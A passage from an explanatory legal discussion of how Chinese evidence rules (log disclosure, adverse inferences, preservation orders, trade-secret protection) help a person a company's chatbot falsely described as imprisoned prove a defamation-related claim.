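She should then apply for the log of that one conversation, giving the date and the manager's account and explaining what the log will prove. The company has a fair reason to resist a request for everything its chatbot has written about anyone called Lin, but hardly any reason to resist this narrower one. If it has the log and refuses to produce it, the judge may accept that the log contains the prison story. Lin would still have to prove her lost wages and, for the period before her complaint, that the company was careless.

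The company's test results could help show that it was careless. If it withholds those too, Lin can assert that they showed the app inventing convictions, and the judge may believe her. A judge should be more cautious here, because Lin knows what was in the manager's answer but can only guess at the test results. The inference is reasonable if other evidence shows that the company ran such tests, and much weaker if she is only speculating that it did.

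Honest companies also benefit from producing logs. Anyone can fake a picture of a chatbot conversation in a few minutes, and a genuine log is the simplest way to expose the fake. Zhao notes that a claimant who uses AI to fabricate evidence risks a fine or detention and may face prosecution.

### If the company never kept a log

If the log no longer exists, the adverse inference depends on why it is missing. Suppose the manager read the story on 1 March and Lin complained on 10 April. If the company deleted the conversation on 20 April, it already knew about the dispute and should have kept the log. Under the 2019 provisions, a party that destroys a document to stop the other side from using it faces a stronger inference, in which the judge may accept the fact the document would have proved. If the company deletes every conversation after seven days and deleted this one on 8 March, before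 Lin complained, it was not hiding anything from her. She would have to rely on the screenshot and the forwarded message, which may well be enough to prove what the chatbot wrote.

The case is harder when a company had a duty to keep the log and did not. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network operation and security incidents for at least six months. A company could argue that it must therefore record when the manager connected, but not what the chatbot told him. The deep synthesis rules also require providers to keep logs but refer to other laws for the details. The Personal Information Protection Law limits storage to the shortest time necessary, and many users would not want a company to keep their questions about illness or divorce for years.

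The general time limit gives Lin three years to sue, but even a full six-month log could disappear long before then. So she should ask the company in her first complaint to keep the conversation, and apply to the court to preserve it if the company might not. If the matter is urgent, she can apply before filing the lawsuit. Companies in a supply chain face the same risk when they sue each other. In *AI 纠纷解决（一）*, 赵宇先, 叶志豪 and 陆利锋 (2026) warn that electronic evidence in AI contract disputes is very easily lost, and note that the revised Arbitration Law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires courts to deal promptly with requests to preserve it.

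### Trade secrets and unexplained answers

A company may say that its logs or training records contain trade secrets, and sometimes they do. An app's hidden instructions to a model can be valuable, and so can a laboratory's method for mixing its training data. But secrecy is normally a reason to restrict who sees the evidence, not to withhold it. Chinese courts can examine confidential evidence behind closed doors and make the people who see it promise not to use it elsewhere. In Lin's case, the company could produce the conversation with its instructions blacked out. If the laboratory's data matters, an appraiser could search it on the laboratory's premises without giving anyone a copy.

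Even full disclosure may not explain why the model wrote that Lin went to prison. The laboratory may be unable to trace the sentence to any page in its training data. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, because it can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause.

Lin doesn't usually need that explanation. To prove carelessness, she has to show that the company could have expected such errors and that a reasonable check would have stopped this one. An appraiser could ask the old version of the model the manager's question 1,000 times with the original settings. If 50 answers mention prison, the error was not a one-off. The appraiser could then switch on a filter for unsupported accusations and count how many still get through. Neither test requires a theory of how the model works, but both are impossible if the laboratory has deleted the old version.

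### Do these rules make up for the fault standard?

Sun thinks victims' rights depend on the evidence rules. In his view, those rights would be meaningless if courts rigidly applied the traditional rules on proof, because ordinary people cannot get access to parameters, training logs and operating records. The adverse inference also gives a company a reason to produce its test results, since it can expect to lose if it hides them, and therefore a reason to test properly.

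The objection is that the most important rule is discretionary. The court "may" draw the inference, so Lin cannot know before she sues whether a refusal to produce evidence will help her. 程 thinks procedure sometimes matters more than the rules on liability, but says this rule's value will depend on how firmly courts use it.

Disclosed records can also be too expensive to use when a claim is small. Suppose Lin's lost wages are 60,000 yuan, and disclosure would raise her chance of proving carelessness from 20 per cent to 60. Her expected award would rise by 24,000 yuan, from 12,000 to 36,000. If she needs an expert to interpret the records and cannot recover the fee, any fee above 24,000 yuan makes the disclosure worthless to her. Hou, who has a million yuan at stake, can easily afford the expert.

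A company also cannot disclose what it does not know. Li Xiaoliang, the Nanjing lawyer, could not prove that he had lost income, and the evidence for that had to come from his own accounts and his clients.

The rules therefore make up for much of the victim's disadvantage when the loss is large and a careless company has kept good records, but they help much less when the claim is small and the company deletes everything after a week. A legislature that wants to keep the fault standard could easily help victims more by requiring companies to keep specified AI records for a set period, and by presuming fault if they don't.
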